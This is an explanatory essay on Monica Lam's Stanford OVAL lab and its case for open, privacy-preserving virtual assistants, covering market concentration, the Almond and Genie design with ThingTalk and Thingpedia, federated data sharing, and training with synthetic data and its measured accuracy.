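# Stanford OVAL's case for open, privacy-preserving virtual assistants

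## Why a few companies' assistants could control personal data and online services

A virtual assistant is software that carries out spoken or typed requests by using a person's accounts, devices and online services. Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri became the best-known examples in the 2010s. People often talk to them through a smart speaker such as Amazon's Echo, which has a microphone and an internet connection. To use an outside service, such as a music player or a bank, the assistant needs an add-on for that service, which Amazon calls a skill.

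The number of smart speakers in the United States rose from 66.7 million to 118.5 million during 2018, according to National Public Radio and Edison Research figures cited by the research firm Incisiv. The New York Times' *Stanford Team Aims at Alexa and Siri With a Privacy-Minded Alternative* (2019) reported that by mid-2019 Amazon had sold more than 100 million Echo and related devices, and Google was close to having its Assistant on a billion devices, including Android phones. About 90 million Americans used smart speakers in November 2021, and Amazon and Google essentially controlled the market, according to *Will the Future of the Internet Be Voice?* from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

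Monica Lam, a professor of computer science at Stanford since 1988, saw a danger in this. She was known for her work on compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. From 2008 she helped lead a National Science Foundation project on an open mobile internet, creating open software to protect privacy and disrupt monopolies, according to the biography accompanying her August 2018 USENIX Security talk, *Solving the Next Billion-People Privacy Problem*. She also helped found Omlet, an open social network for mobile gamers. In September 2019, Lam and Alex Varanese announced a new lab in Stanford HAI's *The Stanford Open Virtual Assistant Lab (OVAL)*. The lab would develop Almond, an open-source assistant that already existed as a prototype.

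Lam had made most of the case for such a lab by the summer of 2018, in the USENIX talk and in one a month earlier at the Computing Research Association's Snowbird conference. The company behind an assistant gains access to the data in all of a user's accounts. It also becomes the intermediary between that user and every business that wants to sell to them. Skills for one assistant do not work on another, so a newcomer has little to offer, while the leader learns from more and more data. Lam warned that if one or two companies won this market, assistants could become the biggest threat to privacy and to the open internet.

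### Access to every account

A search engine collects what people type into it. To do more for its user, an assistant needs access to the user's other accounts, such as email, calendar, bank, thermostat and security camera. Lam told The New York Times that a monopoly assistant platform would have "more knowledge than Amazon, Facebook and Google combined." Devices that run assistants also pick up speech in places where people expect privacy. Lam gave the example of Wynn Resorts, which had put Amazon Echo speakers in its Las Vegas hotel rooms. She said that what happens in Las Vegas might now end up in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters.

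Lam also worried about what companies could infer from the data they collected. In an interview with Mare, Leiden University's newspaper, Lam imagined doctors following their patients' blood pressure through an assistant. With readings from enough patients, the company behind the assistant could find patterns and try to improve the patients' blood pressure itself, taking over part of the doctor's job. Lam asked whether one or two companies would profit from this, or many.

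Amazon's handling of Alexa recordings gives some support to the fear about companies controlling personal data. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely, failing to honour requests to delete recordings and location data, and using unlawfully kept data to improve Alexa. The FTC said that when users asked for deletion, Amazon removed the files from some databases but kept transcripts in others. For at least a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings, though many had no business need for them. Amazon discovered in early 2018 that it was failing to delete location data, but did not fully fix the problem until early 2022. A federal court ordered the company to pay $25 million and to delete voice and location data when users ask, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees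 to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

Amazon settled, so no court tested the allegations. They concern what people said to Alexa and where they were. Neither agency accused Amazon of taking data from users' bank or email accounts, the wider access at the core of Lam's claim. The European Commission's *Final report* (2022) on its inquiry into voice assistants and other connected consumer devices comes closer to that claim. The Commission found that a company running an assistant can collect information about how people use another firm's service, even when that firm does not actively share any. However, companies in the inquiry said that nobody had yet made much progress in using such data for advertising.

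Until March 28, 2025, American owners of three Echo models could have the device process their commands itself, so that the audio never went to Amazon. Amazon removed this setting because its new generative AI features run in its own data centres, as SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reported. Customers can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but the recordings now have to reach Amazon first. Fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the setting, which gives Amazon a commercial reason not to bring it back but is weak evidence about demand for privacy, since most Echo models never offered it.

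### Standing between buyers and sellers

The company behind an assistant can also influence where its users spend money. In the USENIX slides, Lam described the assistant as an intermediary for all digital services, with control over the choice of vendors. Lam's grant proposal from about late 2018, *Autonomy and Privacy with Open Federated Virtual Assistants*, gives the example that the company could use its access to people's accounts to find those with the best credit ratings and offer them banking services. Lam thought mature assistants would threaten every firm that sells to consumers, from grocers to makers of household devices, and told Mare that Alexa was unlikely to make it easy to buy from Amazon's rivals.

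Speech may make this kind of steering easier. The journalism site NewsLab contrasts a search page, which shows many results at once, with a smart speaker, which may give someone looking for a plumber a single name. Advisers to the UK government warned that a move away from screens could make the large platforms' devices "key gateways to the web", though they considered the long-term effect debatable.

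In the Snowbird talk *Almond*, Lam cited recent precedents. Google and Apple took 30% of revenues in their app stores. Google and Facebook collected 60% of digital marketing revenue, and American newspapers' advertising income had fallen from $50 billion in 2006 to $18 billion in 2016. Tim Wu, a Columbia University law professor who studies economic concentration on the internet, agreed with the comparison. He told The New York Times that operating systems and browsers had presented the same situation, which he called "competitively dangerous". The law article *How Digital Assistants Can Harm our Economy, Privacy, and Democracy* makes a similar case.

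Not everyone expected a monopoly. Project DISCO, a technology-industry policy blog, suggested that large companies would use assistants to compete with each other, which might undercut talk of a tech cartel. If people reached everything by voice, it would matter less which company's phone or computer they owned, much as Netscape's browser had once threatened to make Windows less important.

The European Commission's inquiry is better evidence than either forecast, because more than 200 companies answered its questionnaires. It found that Amazon, Google and Apple largely decided how other firms' products could connect to the leading assistants and operating systems. Other firms had to go through certification, which the three usually controlled alone, and sign standard terms that only prominent partners could negotiate. Companies complained that pre-installed or default services were often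 the platform owner's own. Some said the leading providers tried to keep rival assistants off the same device as their own. Many feared losing their direct relationship with customers.

Lam was right that the three companies had power over access, as the Commission found. The claim of favouritism is harder to judge because it rests on accusations from companies that compete with the three or depend on them, and the Commission left any question of illegal conduct to separate investigations. The Commission also found that people still used phone apps more than voice assistants to reach their devices and services, so a business without access to Alexa had other ways to reach its customers. However, Apple and Google also controlled the leading phone operating systems.

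### Skills that work on only one platform

Lam uses the term "linguistic web" for all the services that people can reach by talking to an assistant. On the ordinary web, a business hosts its own pages and any browser can open them. With the commercial assistants, Lam pointed out at Snowbird, the platform owner instead hosts the entries that link a spoken command to a service.

In the essay announcing OVAL, Lam and Varanese asked readers of Stanford HAI to imagine that every browser connected to its own private internet. Anyone with a website would have to rebuild it for each browser, and people would find different things online depending on their browser. Similarly, a bank with an Alexa skill had to do the work again to appear on Google Assistant. Alexa had 40,000 skills when Lam wrote the grant proposal and 100,000 by September 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *An Open-Source Challenger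 to Popular Virtual Assistants* (2020). A new assistant faced a worse problem than the bank because it started with no skills, and few businesses would write them for an assistant without users. Lam likened the result to AOL, the 1990s online service that tried to keep its subscribers inside a "walled garden" of its own content. OVAL's remedy was Thingpedia, a public catalogue that every assistant could use.

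Google's counterpart to Alexa skills was the Conversational Action, a voice app that an outside developer wrote for Google Assistant. Google removed all of them on June 13, 2023, according to its *Conversational Actions sunset overview*. It also took down the public directory. Developers could download their files beforehand, but they could no longer offer the apps on Google Assistant. Google kept smart-home controls and a system that connects the Assistant to Android apps, and it encouraged developers to build for that system. Android Police expected users to notice little, since few people seemed to use the voice apps.

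The closure bears out Lam's warning about dependence. Google shut down its Assistant's entire catalogue in a day, whereas no browser maker could have taken down every website. But Lam had also expected these catalogues to become a second web, valuable enough for companies to fight over, and Google gave its own up after about seven years. Developers who followed Google's advice went back to Android apps, so they still depended on a platform that Google controls.

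Platforms are also split in Europe. The European Commission found that common standards such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth prevail for connections between devices, but that formal standards could not compete with the leading companies' own technology for applications and user interfaces. About 60% of the companies in its inquiry wanted more standardisation, but the owners of the major proprietary technologies were typically not among them.

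### Whether data keeps the leader ahead

Virtual assistants of the 2010s learned from examples of what people say, each annotated with its meaning. Companies got the examples from paid workers or their own customers and paid experts to annotate them. The assistant with the most users therefore had the most training data, improved faster and attracted still more users. Stanford HAI said the data that consumers share with Google and Amazon reinforces the two companies' dominance. Amazon's own researchers said its vast amounts of data would give it a meaningful advantage, and the company had 10,000 employees working on Alexa in 2018, The New York Times reported.

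Evidence up to early 2022 supported the same conclusion. The FTC noted that the recordings of children Amazon kept were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. Companies told the European Commission that a new general-purpose assistant was unlikely in the short term because it would be almost prohibitively expensive to develop and run. The Commission added that a lack of data could make it even harder to enter the market.

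That forecast held for less than a year. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot with a far better command of language than the assistants on smart speakers. OpenAI sold no speakers and had no archive of household voice commands; it had trained its models mostly on written text. In January 2025 it added Operator, an agent that could fill in forms and order groceries through a web browser. Despite its recordings, Amazon had to rebuild its assistant around the same kind of technology, and KIRO 7 reported the launch of the generative version, Alexa+, in 2025.

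Events have weakened this reason for expecting a lasting duopoly more than any other that Lam gave. Recordings of people asking for music and timers gave companies little protection against a competitor with a better language model. Small competitors may still find it hard to enter, because training such a model is very expensive. The privacy problem also remains if the leader changes, because any company that runs a popular agent will learn a great deal about its users and may have access to more of their accounts than Alexa did.

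### Why privacy would need competition

Lam thought that stricter privacy law alone would not be enough, and the USENIX slides call open competition a "pre-requisite to privacy". A right to refuse a company's terms is of little use to someone whose only alternative is to go without the service. On the radio show The Future of Everything, Lam said that without open competition people are "kind of stuck" with whatever the platforms provide. Lam also quoted Wu's remark that convenience can make other options "unthinkable", and concluded that a private assistant would have to be at least as convenient as Alexa.

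European law gives people the right to move their data from one company to another. Lam regarded this as the first systematic attempt to loosen the large platforms' control over personal information by structural means, but it did little for users of voice assistants. The European Commission found that they had fewer ways to move their data than users of other connected products. One assistant may not be able to import commands from another, and several companies told the Commission that assistant providers limit transfers out of their own ecosystems. The right is of little use unless another assistant can accept the data, which supports Lam's view that the technology has to change as well as the law.

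Writing for Stanford HAI, Lam and Varanese said there was nothing inherently wrong with a company controlling the data that passes through its assistant. Advertising can pay for cheaper speakers and free services, and some people will gladly accept that control in exchange. They objected that the market offered no alternative, even for health or financial information. In the grant proposal, Lam expected people to be able to choose among free assistants with advertising, paid assistants that respect privacy, and home servers for those who want to keep their own data.

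This concession leaves the argument open to an objection from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, an economics research organisation. Where companies earn their money from behavioural advertising, more competition can make privacy worse, since each company has a reason to profile people more closely than its rivals do. The objection applies to Lam's own plan, because some of its assistants would depend on advertising. Lam's claim that privacy is unlikely without alternatives still stands, but alternatives are not enough unless people choose the private ones. Lam was hopeful that they would, telling Picovoice, a company that sells on-device voice software, that consumers think they must give up privacy for convenience only because the large companies do not offer both.

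Lam also believed there was little time, and one of the last Snowbird slides reads "Last Chance for Privacy and Open Competition". Lam told Mare that people had predicted Facebook's troubles in 2008, but nobody could do much about them once two billion people used its services. The grant proposal makes the same point with Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Linux never displaced Windows on the desktop because Windows was already well entrenched by the time Linux could compete.

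Open assistants probably have another chance, because generative AI has reopened the market for assistants much as smartphones reopened the market for operating systems. Continuing the desktop example, Lam explained to Mare that when smartphones arrived, Android, which runs on Linux, beat Microsoft's Windows Phone. But although much of Android's code is open, Google was still one of the three companies that, according to the European Commission, set the terms on which everyone else could connect. An open-source assistant could end up the same way if one company ran the service that most people used.

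## How the open assistant was designed to keep data with its owner

Lam's group tried to avoid dependence on any one company by separating the parts of an assistant that need personal data from the parts that do not. The catalogue of services, Thingpedia, is public and the same for everyone. The assistant, Almond, holds one person's logins and data. Lam wanted people to run it on their own devices or choose among many companies to host it. Giovanni Campagna, Lam's doctoral student and Almond's main developer, blamed commercial assistants' privacy problem on their centralised architecture. Campagna's thesis, *Genie* (2021), presents the separation as the remedy.

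### From a sentence to a program

Almond first turns a request into a short program. Lam demonstrated this at USENIX Security with Bob, an imaginary asthma patient who wants to know where he has trouble breathing. "When I use my inhaler, get my GPS location," Bob tells Almond, "if it is not home, write it to logfile in Box." Box is an online file-storage service. A neural network called LUInet translates the sentence into ThingTalk, a small programming language that the group designed for assistants:

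```
monitor @Inhaler-use()
  => @GPS(), location <> "home"
  => @Box-write(file="logfile", data=location)
```

A ThingTalk program has up to three parts: when to act, what information to get, and what to do with it. Here, `monitor` makes the program run each time Bob uses the inhaler. The second line gets his location and applies a filter (`<>` means "is not equal to"), so the third line writes the location to the file only if he is not at home. Simpler requests need fewer parts. "Turn on the light" has only an action, which Almond carries out at once, and a question about the weather only requires getting information, which Almond shows to the user.

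Almond translates the program back into English and asks the user to confirm it, which gives the user a chance to catch LUInet's mistakes before Almond posts a message or unlocks a door. Almond builds the confirmation from fixed phrases stored with each function, which makes it easier to guarantee that the English matches the program but also makes the English clumsy. When Lam and four co-authors tested a 2017 prototype on 13 computer science students, the confirmations sometimes confused the students, who could not be sure that Almond had understood. They were happy to type commands for reminders and notifications, but preferred menus for posting to social media or programming cameras and locks, because the confirmations did not give them enough confidence where a mistake would do the most harm.

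After the user confirms, the program runs on the user's own device. To connect a Twitter account, for example, Almond downloads the code for Twitter from Thingpedia and sends the user to Twitter's login page. It then saves the access token, a digital key to the account, on the device. IFTTT, a popular website for linking services with "if this, then that" rules, could also automate such tasks, but users had to give IFTTT access to their accounts.

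### What a Thingpedia entry contains

Each entry in Thingpedia describes a device or service in a form that both LUInet and the assistant can use. It includes code for connecting to the service, instructions for logging in, and a list of functions. Each function has example sentences, follow-up questions for missing details, and the phrase Almond uses for confirmation. The entry for a security camera has a function that takes no inputs and returns the address of a picture, whether the camera saw a person, and whether it detected motion.

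In late 2018, the Alexa and Google catalogues recorded a function's inputs but not its results, according to Lam's grant proposal. Alexa could request the weather from Weather.com and read out the reply, but it could not use the reply to remind someone to take an umbrella whenever rain was forecast for the next day. Because Thingpedia labels the results, a ThingTalk program can test whether a camera detected motion and pass the picture to any other function that accepts one, without anyone having to write a special skill for that combination.

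The group had to revise this design to make it work with LUInet. Thingpedia originally listed events, such as the arrival of a new tweet, separately from information a user could look up, such as existing tweets. Services varied in which of these they offered, and the overlap made accurate translation impossible. The group merged the two kinds of function. If a service sends no alerts, Almond now checks it repeatedly for changes.

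Making similar services interchangeable was harder. The 2017 paper said that Bob could replace a Jawbone fitness wristband with a Fitbit and keep using the same commands. More than a year later, Lam acknowledged that each catalogue entry still used its provider's own functions and terms, so people might not know the right words for a particular product. Lam planned to standardise the functions and terms as the catalogue grew.

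Lam also wanted Thingpedia to be useful to businesses that had no interest in Almond. An entry holds all the information that an Alexa or Google Assistant skill needs, so a company could describe its service once and offer it on all three assistants. That gave companies a reason to contribute even while Almond had few users. However, Amazon and Google decided whether to accept the skills, and Google stopped accepting any in 2023.

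Sixty students in a Stanford class, most of them graduate students in computer science, wrote 57 Thingpedia entries, of which 45 worked. The average entry needed 195 lines of code, and much of the difficulty was in connecting to devices with unusual login methods. A programmer could manage this, but Thingpedia could not grow as Wikipedia had, through contributions from people who couldn't program.

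### How assistants share data

People who want to share something online usually need accounts with the same company, or they hand over a password that opens the whole account. Lam proposed letting their assistants handle the sharing. Assistants on different people's devices or with different hosts would send each other ThingTalk programs through a common protocol, much as email servers exchange messages. Lam calls these federated assistants.

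In Lam's main example, a father wants to know when his daughter Alice's security camera detects motion. His assistant translates the request into ThingTalk and sends the program to Alice's assistant, which checks it against the rules she has set. If a rule allowed the request, the program would run and Alice would receive a notice. No rule does, so her assistant describes the program in English and asks for permission, which Alice grants "only if I'm not home."

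Alice's assistant saves her answer as a rule for her father's requests and starts monitoring the camera. When the camera detects motion, the assistant checks the location of Alice's phone. If she is out, it sends the event to her father's assistant, which notifies him. He never receives her password and does not need an account with the company that made the camera.

The father can still learn something Alice did not choose to tell him. If he knows the condition she set, he can infer from every alert that she is not at home. Her assistant also cannot control what he does with an alert once he has it.

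The same method could reduce how much data researchers collect. Lam planned to use it in a Stanford study of how buildings affect people's wellbeing. The researchers would ask each participant's assistant to analyse that person's text messages and return only an estimate of mood, rather than demand the messages.

Rules can cover a whole program as well as a single function. For example, a lab can let its students post articles to its Facebook account, but only articles tagged "access control" from a particular computing library. If the lab gave separate permissions to search the library and to post on Facebook, students could post anything. Rules can only allow requests, never forbid them, so they cannot contradict each other. If no rule allows a request, the owner decides.

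To check a request against a rule, Almond translates both into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, software that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver looks for a situation that the request would permit but the rule would not. If *p* is the request and *c* is the rule, it tries to find a case that satisfies

*p* and not *c*.

A request obeys the rule if the solver finds no case that breaks it. Suppose Alice's father asks again for every motion alert. The solver finds that this would break her rule when the camera detects motion while she is at home. Instead of rejecting the request, Alice's assistant can add her condition to the program and check her location each time the camera detects motion. The result is the least restrictive version of her father's request that still obeys the rule.

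In a test that Lam reported at USENIX Security, the solver handled 50 rules about the same functions in 0.4 seconds. That is fast enough for ordinary use, but the test machine had 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than a phone or a typical home server has.

The solver shows only that a program obeys a rule written in ThingTalk, not that the rule is what Alice meant. If LUInet mistranslated "only if I'm not home", her assistant would enforce the wrong rule. Alice would have to notice the mistake in the confirmation, which could be hard to understand. For example, her assistant described her father's request as one for events where "has motion is equal to true".

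### Whether people wanted to share this way

Lam's group asked 200 people whether they would share 20 personal resources, such as a credit card, a cloud drive or the lock on their front door. About twice as many were willing if they could set conditions. For instance, a parent might let a teenage daughter use a credit card only in restaurants, or only up to $20. The answers suggest that all-or-nothing permissions discourage sharing, but agreeing to a condition in a survey takes much less effort than setting one up.

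To test whether ThingTalk could express the conditions people wanted, the group recruited 60 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers saw three examples of sharing but no description of the language, and they made 220 suggestions. ThingTalk could express 85% of them. Almond could have supported 70% at the time, and the other 15% needed functions Thingpedia did not yet have. Another 6% were impossible to enforce. For example, one worker would lend a friend a library card only if the friend returned the book on time, which software cannot check in advance.

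Twenty people also tried a prototype for sharing without passwords. Eighteen liked the concept and 14 liked the prototype. One called the idea "totally new and great" but said it had a "high barrier to entry". That barrier matters more for federated assistants than for most software, because people can't use one to share with someone until that person installs one too.

These were small studies of a design the group never claimed to have finished. In Robino's interview *What's Next for Stanford University Open-Source Virtual Assistant Almond* (2020), Campagna described the distributed assistant as a research prototype meant to show how useful access control could be. Lam, Campagna and colleagues (2022) still listed sharing among the uses of ThingTalk, but focused on conversations in which one person uses an assistant to complete a transaction.

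### From a catalogue to a voice web

Anyone could contribute to Thingpedia, but it was one catalogue on a Stanford server, and an administrator reviewed each entry before publication. In November 2021, the month Almond became Genie, OVAL proposed a less centralised system, the World Wide Voice Web. Each organisation would use its own website to publish information about its voice agent, the software that answers spoken requests about its services. Stanford HAI reported that Lam compared this to the ordinary web, with the voice agents as web pages and the assistant as the browser.

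Voice Technology Wiki's *Genie* quotes OVAL's example of a restaurant that would provide its menu and a way of placing orders in a standard format, and would receive a ready-made agent for ordering food. Campagna had described an early step towards this to Robino in 2020. Many websites already contain Schema.org markup, standard labels that software can use to interpret the information on a page. OVAL had built a tool that used these labels to create a question-answering skill for any site that had them.

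The voice web would have made it much harder for one company to shut everyone else out, since nobody would host all the agents. Lam still invited people to help build it by contributing to the Thingpedia catalogue, in the abstract of a 2021 conference talk published by the Taiwan AI Academy.

The proposal depended on businesses and assistant makers agreeing on standard formats, which OVAL could not bring about alone. In February 2026, participants in a workshop held by W3C, the main standards body for the web, were still calling for standard protocols for voice agents to communicate with each other and standard ways for users to give consent and delegate tasks.

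### What still left the user's home

Almond never ran entirely on the user's device by default. In the 2017 Android app, the phone stored the user's logins and ran the programs, but it sent each sentence to what Lam and her co-authors called an "anonymous web service" for translation into ThingTalk, because phones did not have enough memory to do it.

The version for Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling home devices, worked in much the same way. Home Assistant's *Almond & Ada* (2019) said that LUInet ran in the cloud by default and that users' privacy was "still partially preserved". LUInet translated a command such as "turn on the lights", but only the Almond server in the home had the details of which lights the user had and how to control them. Almond accepted only text, so Home Assistant offered its cloud subscribers speech recognition through Microsoft's Azure service.

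Two years later, this led to an argument on Home Assistant's forum. Home Assistant's *Demo* (2021) had introduced Genie as "privacy-preserving" and mentioned only the server in the user's home. One user objected that this was misleading, quoting the Stanford team's explanation in a video of the demonstration that speech recognition, speech synthesis and the neural network all ran in the cloud. People could run the neural network themselves if they had a graphics processor and a good deal of memory. Another user replied that plenty of Home Assistant owners had such hardware and that the team had been clear about the requirements. Someone else pointed out that more than half of Home Assistant installations ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that was not powerful enough.

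The critic was right about the announcement, although the Stanford team had answered honestly when asked. Most users could run everything at home in theory, but not in practice.

Keeping the details at home protects little when the command itself is private. LUInet copies free text, such as the wording of a message, from the user's sentence into the program. Someone dictating a message to a doctor would therefore send the whole message to the server, and removing the sender's name would help little if the message mentioned it. Thingpedia also stored anonymised commands from users to train the assistant and to suggest commands to other people.

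Open source code does not solve this problem, because someone who relies on another person's server can read the published code but cannot see what the server records. Campagna told Robino that it was trivial to detect a free software app that collected more data than it claimed, but this is much easier when the software runs on the user's own machine. Stanford also hosted a complete version of the assistant, called Almond Web. According to Home Assistant's documentation, Almond Web could control a home only if the owner made the Home Assistant system accessible from the internet. Its users had to trust Stanford with the kind of access that Lam did not want to give Amazon.

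Some assistants already worked without the cloud. Boing Boing's *Rhasspy* (2020) described an open-source assistant that ran on a Raspberry Pi with no internet connection. But a Home Assistant developer wrote on its forum in 2019 that open-source speech recognition worked well only when it knew every possible sentence in advance. It did badly on the free-form speech that Almond was meant to understand. Whisper, an open speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, made free-form speech easier to recognize at home, and Home Assistant's *Year of the Voice* (2023) offered it to users. Home Assistant now offers full speech processing at home only on powerful machines, and a limited list of phrases or its own cloud service for weaker ones.

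Even an assistant that runs entirely at home has to tell a service what the user wants from it. The inhaler program sends Bob's location to Box, and nothing in the code encrypts it first, although Lam wrote in the grant proposal that Bob's programs would run on his home server "without a third party seeing any of the data". The camera functions in Thingpedia were for cameras made by Nest, which Google owns, so Alice's rules would limit what her father could see but not what Google could. The design does prevent a single company from seeing everything that passes through the assistant, which was Lam's main concern. Box would receive Bob's location but would not learn from Almond what he watched on television or how much money he had in the bank.

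Lam proposed contracts in ThingTalk that would specify who else could receive the data that services already hold. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, would log the contracts and each transfer. Patients could use a contract to let any emergency room see their medical records, and could later check who had seen them. But the log could only include transfers that the hospital or company reported.

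## Training an assistant without the large companies' data

To learn to translate requests into programs, LUInet needed examples of sentences paired with the matching programs. OVAL had few users to supply the sentences and little money to have them labelled. In the grant proposal, Lam called this a chicken-and-egg problem, because an assistant needs real commands to become good, but people won't use it until it is.

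### What labelling cost

Thousands of Amazon workers around the world listened to Alexa recordings, typed out what customers had said and fed the text back into the system, according to Newcomb's *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I* (2019). Amazon said the workers heard an extremely small share of interactions and could not identify the customers. After a reviewer leaked confidential Dutch recordings, Google said in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* that reviewers listened to about 0.2% of audio snippets.

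Transcription was the easier part. For complicated commands, experts also had to write out each sentence's meaning in Amazon's own formal notation, which could represent two sentences asking for the same thing differently. Amazon kept this notation for itself and gave outside developers a simpler system. Even Amazon found the work hard to sustain. Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), all four of whom worked on Alexa, wrote in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* that manual labelling becomes "prohibitively costly and time consuming" as an assistant takes on more subjects.

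OVAL could not afford to copy this method, and listening to customers would have defeated the purpose of a private assistant. Campagna told Robino that the group's research had therefore come to focus strongly on reducing the need for labelled real data.

### How the Genie toolkit makes its own examples

Lam's group decided to generate the examples by computer. When the computer builds a sentence and its program together, nobody has to label the sentence. An earlier project called Sempre had generated one stiff sentence for each program and paid people to rephrase it, and the group began similarly.

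The group's first attempt failed, partly because the paid workers were not used to commands of the form "when this happens, do that". They often got the meaning wrong or changed only a word or two. ThingTalk also caused problems, which the group reduced by merging events and lookups into one kind of function. The group also gave every program one standard form, with its conditions and inputs in a fixed order, so that LUInet would not have to learn several ways of writing the same program. In a later test, removing this standard form lowered accuracy on realistic commands from 68% to 63%.

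Campagna, Lam and three colleagues described the improved method in a 2019 paper called *Genie*, a name Campagna's later thesis shares. Developers first write templates. Some pair a phrase with a function, such as "my Dropbox files" with the function that lists them. Others join phrases the way ThingTalk joins functions. For example, the toolkit joins "when I modify a file in Dropbox" and "send a Slack message" into two sentences, one beginning with the event and the other ending with it, and pairs both with the same program. It samples combinations at random because there are far too many to list. The group wrote 1,119 templates of the first kind and 145 of the second, from which the toolkit produced 1.7 million sentences in about 25 minutes.

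Many of these sentences are clumsy, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rephrase a small sample. Each worker writes two versions of a sentence, because people asked for one made only the most obvious change and people asked for three struggled to think of them. Other workers check the results. The toolkit then swaps in different song titles, names and messages from a collection of 7.8 million values. In 2019 this produced 3.6 million training sentences, and training took about ten hours on a machine with one graphics processor. The developers then study the network's mistakes, write more templates and repeat the process.

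Stanford HAI illustrated the templates with "What is the X of Y?" With "address" for X and "restaurant" for Y, the toolkit produces "What is the address of the restaurant?" and this program:

```
[address] of Restaurant
```

More templates can narrow the choice of restaurant. "What is the address of the 5-star restaurant with at least 100 reviews?" becomes:

```
[address] of Restaurant,
  aggregateRating.ratingValue = 5 &&
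  aggregateRating.reviewCount >= 100
```

The long names are Schema.org's labels for a restaurant's average rating and its number of reviews. The same template also produces "What is the author of the book?", but another template uses "who" when the answer is a person. *Schema2QA* (Xu, Campagna and colleagues, 2020) used the same roughly 800 general templates for every subject. For each new subject, a developer only had to add about 100 phrases, such as "serves Chinese food" and "Chinese restaurant" for the type of cuisine.

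### Why accuracy fell on realistic commands

In 2018, Lam reported 89% accuracy in the Snowbird slides and 77% in the grant proposal. The two figures come from different datasets and different kinds of network, so the lower one does not mean LUInet got worse. Both are for paraphrased commands, and the slides list "real user input" as future work.

Paraphrases make an easy test because each one began as a sentence from a template, so high scores on them can be misleading. In the 2019 paper, a network trained on 8,195 paraphrases from the original ThingTalk scored 95% when the test used programs it had already seen, 48% on paraphrases that combined functions in new ways, and about 40% on realistic commands.

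To get realistic commands for the improved system, the group showed workers phrases for 15 randomly chosen skills, took the list away and asked them to write commands they would find useful. The group also took descriptions of popular rules from IFTTT and edited them into commands. A translation counted as correct only if the whole program was right. The group then compared three ways of training the network:

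| Training sentences | New paraphrases | Workers' own commands | IFTTT commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases only | 82% | 46% | 49% |
| Synthetic only | 48% | 53% | 51% |
| Both | 87% | 62% | 63% |

The synthetic sentences helped most where people wrote freely, because they covered many more combinations of functions than anyone could pay workers to rephrase. But at 62% accuracy, more than a third of commands still failed, and these were typed commands, with no errors from speech recognition. On a separate set of realistic commands, the network got 77% right when the program was in its training data and only 30% when it was not.

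Templates could not supply every word that people use. The paper gives "autoreply" and "retweet" as examples of vocabulary that the network has to learn from real data, and suggests releasing a beta version of the assistant to collect such data. Stanford HAI's statement that the toolkit "eliminates the need for eavesdropping on customers" was true only of the initial training, since the group still expected to improve the assistant with its users' commands.

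### Questions about restaurants

The toolkit did better on questions than on commands. For *Schema2QA*, Xu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of five subjects: restaurants, people, films, books and music. They used no real questions in training and had workers rephrase less than 2% of the synthetic ones. The networks translated 69.7% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy was 79% for questions that mentioned one property, such as a restaurant's rating, and 45% for those with three or more.

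Xu and colleagues also put the restaurant questions to the commercial assistants. Their system again scored 69.7%, against 51% for Siri, 42% for Google Assistant and 41% for Alexa. They graded it more strictly, since *Schema2QA* had to produce exactly the right program, while the commercial assistants only had to give a right answer. But the test also favored their system, because the people who wrote the questions had seen a list of the properties in its database, and a network trained only on restaurants doesn't have to identify a question's topic.

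In a second test, workers could ask anything about restaurants. The database had the information for only 169 of their 300 questions. On those 169, *Schema2QA* scored 60%, about the same as Google Assistant, 7 points below Siri and 15 above Alexa. A handful of researchers had matched a commercial assistant on one subject without any customer data. This strongly suggests that labelling was less of a barrier than it seemed, though it is weaker evidence that they could have built a rival to all of Google Assistant.

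### Conversations

Most bookings take several exchanges, which are harder to imitate than single questions. *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning with Synthesized Data for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (Campagna, Foryciarz and colleagues, 2020) introduces a general model of booking conversations, with 13 stages, such as greeting and searching, and 34 permitted moves between them. The toolkit used this model to generate whole dialogues.

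The researchers tested this approach on MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations between people about hotels, restaurants, trains, taxis and attractions. After each exchange, the network has to list everything the user has asked for so far, such as seafood at 15:45 on Thursday. For the restaurant test, the researchers replaced every real conversation that involved a restaurant with synthetic ones before training the network. It got the full list right 45% of the time, compared with 64% for a network trained on all the real conversations and 17% for one trained with no restaurant data. Across most subjects, synthetic dialogues gave about two-thirds of the accuracy of real ones.

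A developer could start on a new subject with templates that took a few hours to write, but the network still learned from real, labelled conversations about the other subjects. Adding synthetic dialogues to the complete set of real ones made almost no difference.

The next step was to add back a little real data. *A Few-Shot Semantic Parser for Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues* (2020) calls synthetic dialogues alone "poor approximations of real-life conversations". A network trained on both kinds of data reached 79% on a version of the MultiWOZ test that experts had relabelled, so the figure is not comparable with the earlier ones. *ThingTalk* (2022) reports that this took only 2% of the usual amount of training data, and that synthetic data and automatic paraphrasing raised the result by 6 points over the labelled conversations alone.

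### The argument over data in 2019

In a June 2019 New York Times article about Almond, the Stanford group argued that Amazon's approach could never cope with the complexity and variety of human language, even with thousands of employees. Amazon's researchers thought their vast data would give them the advantage. Tom Gruber, one of the researchers behind Siri, had recently left Apple and doubted that any breakthrough would soon give assistants humanlike understanding. He pointed to the "massive ambiguity" of a question when the assistant does not know its subject, a difficulty that OVAL's restaurant test avoided.

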